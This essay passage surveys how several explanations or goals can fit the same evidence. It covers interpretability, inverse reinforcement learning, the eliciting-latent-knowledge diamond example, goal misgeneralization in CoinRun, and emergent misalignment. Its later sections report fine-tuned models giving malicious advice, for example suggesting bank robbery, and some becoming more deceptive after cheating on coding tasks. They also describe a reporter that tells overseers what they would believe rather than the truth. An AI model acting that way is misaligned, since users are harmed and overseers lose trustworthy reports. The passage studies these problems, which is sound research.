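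In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as exclusive or, then listed every possible explanation that met the usual standards of the field. Some researchers first look for a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, then interpret that part. Many different parts could reproduce the behaviour, and each had many possible interpretations. Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for internal values that play the role of its variables. They then change those values to check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms passed this check on the same network, and a single algorithm could match the network in more than one place.

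Several explanations can fit the same internal measurements, just as several functions can fit the same input-output examples. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and shows how to change it may be good enough, even if other explanations would do the same. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses needs stricter standards. Their study used tiny networks. A larger network might have fewer valid explanations because there is more to account for, or it might have more because explanations can draw on more parts.

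Linear probes have a similar weakness, since they can find information that the network never uses. Vafa and colleagues chose to study behaviour partly for this reason. They note that probes of Othello networks gave different results depending on whether the researchers described each piece by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player about to move, even though the two descriptions contain the same information about the game.

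### What "understood" can mean

The tests described above can give different results for the same system. Gemini often stated the right rule for an image but drew the wrong grid. GPT-3.5 produced the outputs of two mixed functions but could not say which functions they were. A researcher who says that a system has understood a rule therefore has to say which test it passed. One workable definition is that a system has understood the rule if the examiner has ruled out every other explanation on her list, such as a memorized table, a rule about the digits that stand for colours, or an ellipse fitted to past positions. This makes the claim testable, but it could still be wrong if the true explanation is missing from the list.

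Some philosophers would accept a definition of this kind. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to understand something is to be able to do a range of things with it, such as applying it to new cases and correcting mistakes. On his view, there is no further hidden event that tests could fail to detect. Vafa and colleagues adopt a similar standard when they use a network's extrapolations to judge whether it has learned Newton's mechanics. Beger and colleagues reject accuracy as a sufficient test but look for better evidence of the same general kind in the rules that models state.

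Ned Block argued against purely behavioural tests in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would pass any test within that length, but only by looking up answers its programmers had thought of. Likewise, a table of 12,769 entries would correctly answer every problem in the addition network's task.

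Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that such tables quickly become impossible to build. A table of all sums of two twenty-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, so a system that correctly answers random questions from that range must be computing the sums in some way. This reply rules out the table, but not a method that computes the right answers in an unintended way, as Claude did with the middle colour. An examiner can look inside the system for such a method, but she then faces the problem that Méloux and colleagues describe.

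Others hold that no test of this sort could be enough, because understanding requires a connection to something outside the task. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the words mean, since meaning links words to what speakers intend to communicate, often about the world. On this view, a model that defines "haiku", writes haikus and spots faulty ones might still not understand the word. Someone who accepts Ryle's account will ask what the missing connection would allow the model to do. If it would allow the model to do a further task, the examiner can add that task to her tests. If the connection would not change anything the model does, the disagreement is about what "understand" means, and more data about the model will not settle it.

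## When the hidden function is what people want

In the last two sections, the examiner could work out the right answer to every test she set. She can't do this if the hidden function is what a person wants, because nobody can write down how good every possible outcome would be for that person. The only evidence is what the person does and says, and people often act against their own interests.

### Inferring goals from choices

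In reinforcement learning, a system receives a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and learns to choose actions that earn high rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from someone's actions. Most methods assume that people choose the best action apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational the person is.

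Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two unknowns, a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function represents what she wants. The planner contains all her skill and biases, and it turns a reward function into a *policy*, a choice for every situation. They assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so a shortage of data can't be the problem.

Suppose Ruth picks an apple when she orders dessert a day ahead, but takes cake when both are on the table. If these are the only two situations, these two choices are her whole policy, and several pairs of planner and reward function produce it.

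| How Ruth chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She picks what she wants | the apple when ordering ahead, the cake at the table |
| She gives in to temptation at the table | the apple both times |
| She orders what looks respectable | the cake both times |
| She picks what she wants least | the cake when ordering ahead, the apple at the table |
| She follows a habit, whatever she wants | anything, or nothing |

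An assistant that has to bring Ruth a dessert at the table needs to know which pair of planner and reward function is the true one, and her choices don't reveal it. If a reward function specifies only which dessert is better in each situation, there are four reward functions and four policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each reward function, exactly 64 planners produce Ruth's choices. So if all pairs were equally likely beforehand, the four reward functions are still equally likely after the learner has seen everything she does.

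A learner that saw all eight inputs in the three-bit case would know the target, but here the learner has seen every input and still knows nothing about the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They also cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an assistant in this position does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

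### Why simplicity does not help

The no-free-lunch theorem loses its force if simple functions get more weight, so one might hope that a simplicity prior would also pick out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't. They construct three *degenerate* pairs from the policy alone:

- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
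- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these takes only a few short instructions on top of a description of the policy. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy, so every such pair contains a description of the policy and can't be much shorter than the degenerate ones. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

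If the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair might take 1,020, and a pair that describes the person's real goals and biases might take 1,100. A simplicity prior would then give the degenerate pair 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as much weight. No observation could reduce this ratio, because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

The claim that the true pair is longer is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a realistic planner has to include many numerical details. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can change how someone describes her own values. These details make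 the conjecture plausible, but it is hard to prove without a formal definition of a reasonable pair.

Another part of their argument doesn't need the conjecture. If we take any pair that fits and reverse the sign of every reward, the behaviour stays the same as long as the planner reverses the signs again before it plans. The new pair takes about as long to describe, but under it the person wants the opposite. The two descriptions may differ by a few bits, but the true one isn't guaranteed to be shorter. As always with description length, a contrived language could make any chosen pair the simplest.

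### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People regularly judge what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Two such assumptions are enough to settle what Ruth wants. If her tastes are the same on both occasions, and she chooses well when she orders ahead, she wants the apple both times.

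Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind would make it possible to infer the rest from data. They cite an early attempt in which a flexible model of the planner starts out nearly rational and is then adjusted to fit a person with systematic biases.

But the assumptions have to be right, and behaviour alone can't confirm them. A common one is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Ruth takes the cake at 80 dinners out of 100, a learner that assumes this will estimate that the cake is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units more to her than the apple. If she was giving in to temptation, more dinners will only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

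Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and stays in when she could fold. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this requires knowing what the program's variables stand for, and the previous section explained that this question may also have several answers.

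### Two ways to answer a question

A similar problem arises when people want a system to report information it has. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake also produces a video that looks good. To predict that video correctly, the system probably has to represent that the diamond is gone.

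Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an extra part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal values. People supply the right answers for cases they can understand. At least two functions fit these answers. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

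| What happens | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | empty stand | "no" | "no" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

The direct translator and the human simulator differ only where the evaluator is wrong, which is where people need the reporter. More labels of the same kind can't separate them, and mistaken labels favour the human simulator because it reproduces the mistakes. Suppose evaluators mislabel 200 cases out of 10,000. Fitting the direct translator to these labels takes about 1,400 extra bits to list the exceptions, so minimum description length selects the human simulator unless its description is more than 1,400 bits longer than the direct translator's.

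Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They count the human simulator as such a failure without claiming that training would find it. They set aside contrived functions, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary training methods to avoid these. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it describes how the labels were made.

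### The CoinRun agent

Researchers have also observed learners that picked up an unintended goal. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural-network agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

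The agent still reaches some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also had to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent might, for example, have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level rather than simply moving right. Further experiments suggested that it was simply moving right, but the researchers accept that other goals might explain its behaviour.

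In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, after some were excluded because the red line blocked the way. Nothing in the training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Going to the gem is a mistake only if the people who trained the agent meant it to look for lines.

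### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also learn something much broader than their examples seem to teach. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When GPT-4o had been trained on incorrect advice about cars and was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned.

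The effect is large but far from universal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice 168 questions from outside those fields, eight times each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time after training on medical advice, 34.5 percent after financial advice and 27.3 percent after sports advice.

"Give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice about everything" both fit a sample that contains only questions about cars. The broader rule is shorter to describe because it has no condition on the topic, but the length of a rule in English is a poor guide to how easily a network learns it, as the parity example showed. Examining the models' internals gives more direct evidence.

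Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal values before and after training, using a tool that separates them into features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score for each answer instead of an answer to copy. A score carries much less information, so they suggest that the broad behaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

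*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any training on bad advice, the model had a small set of internal directions shared by personas in four unrelated fields. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the block also removed the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so it stopped the model from learning either rule rather than making it choose the narrow one.

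*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which is evidence against erosion being the whole explanation.

How far a trained behaviour spreads beyond its examples also depends on how the model is trained. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often models showed a trained behaviour inside and outside the field of their examples. After a standard transformation, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line, which Qwen and Llama models of different sizes shared. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so when the behaviour spread less,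 the model had also learned the examples less well. For unsafe behaviour, training only the network's later layers produced a flatter line, so models could learn the examples well with less spread.

Two copies of a model can also learn different functions from the same examples if their earlier training differed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model without a system prompt, the instructions that set its role, can make the effects of later training under a different prompt spread more widely.

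Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though these models became more deceptive. Training on bad advice written by people produced broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

### Examples that separate the candidates

The most obvious remedy is to add examples on which the candidate functions differ. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. An agent that always ran right could still have collected the coin in at least 98 percent of levels, so a small difference in reward changed what the trained agent learned to do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level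 was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

Some goals need far more variety in the training examples. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over a fairly large area.

A small amount of good data can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to realign a model that had been trained on insecure code.

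Someone has to think of the rival function before they can choose examples that separate it from the intended one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable in which the US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. A picture of an American tank in sunshine would have exposed the problem, but only someone who had noticed the weather would think to include one.

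Someone also has to know the right output for each example. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that would fool other people, and label the results. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label rules out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough person who checks all hundred. This second reporter gets every label right, yet still fails when the AI system exploits a weakness that no person would think of.

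If no available example separates the functions, designers can try to change the inductive bias. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a reporter that simulates a human might miss details that the predictor represents. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal values as random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers vary without being more honest.

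### Learners that abstain

A learner can also refuse to answer when the examples don't determine the answer. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of recognizing such cases *inductive ambiguity identification*. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced one approach, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in 2008. In its simplest form, the learner keeps the whole version space and answers only when every function in it gives the same output. Otherwise it abstains, and a person supplies the answer.

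Four three-bit functions fit the original five examples and have an output that never falls when a 0 becomes a 1. The learner answers 1 on 111, because all four functions do, and abstains on 101 and 110, where they disagree. Each time the learner abstains, the person's answer rules out at least one function. With a class of |*H*| functions, the learner therefore abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times, and it never makes a mistake if the target is in the class.

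That guarantee can require many abstentions. If the class contains "always 1" on twenty-bit inputs and every function that differs from it on exactly one input, and the target is "always 1", a KWIK learner abstains on all 1,048,576 inputs. A learner that guesses 1 until it sees a 0 never abstains and makes at most one mistake.

Other methods allow some mistakes to abstain less often. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places them between KWIK learning, which allows no mistakes, and ordinary online learning, which allows no abstentions. Recent work extends them to cases where an opponent inserts inputs to confuse the learner. The algorithm in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) combines many simple learners, ignores any that have made too many mistakes, and abstains only when all the remaining ones do.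 *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes a procedure whose mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

A learner doesn't always have to abstain when its hypotheses conflict. If a guest's past meals leave open whether she avoids meat or fish, a vegetable dish suits her either way. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) analyses a rule that picks the answer acceptable under the most remaining hypotheses. If some answer is acceptable under all of them, the rule picks such an answer, which must be correct as long as the true hypothesis is among them. If no answer is, seeing a correct one rules out at least one hypothesis, so the number of mistakes is at most one less than the number of hypotheses the learner started with.

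Abstaining protects a learner only from mistaking one function it considers for another. If the target is "*b* and *c* are both 1", the three-bit learner that only counts 1s would answer wrongly on 101 and 110 instead of abstaining. Taylor and colleagues note this limitation, and add that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes of functions, which do not include neural networks.

Asking a person also helps only if their answer is reliable. When the direct translator and the human simulator disagree about the diamond, the person who settles the question has seen the same misleading video and will side with the simulator. Rejecting the plan because the two disagree would be safer, but this requires having both reporters, and nobody knows how to be sure of getting the direct translator. Asking Ruth what she wants has a similar weakness, because her answer is also behaviour, and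 a learner has to assume that it reflects her wishes better than her choices do.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the agents' results. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Trinh and Nguyen found signs that this state did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could not detect that going right no longer led to the coin.
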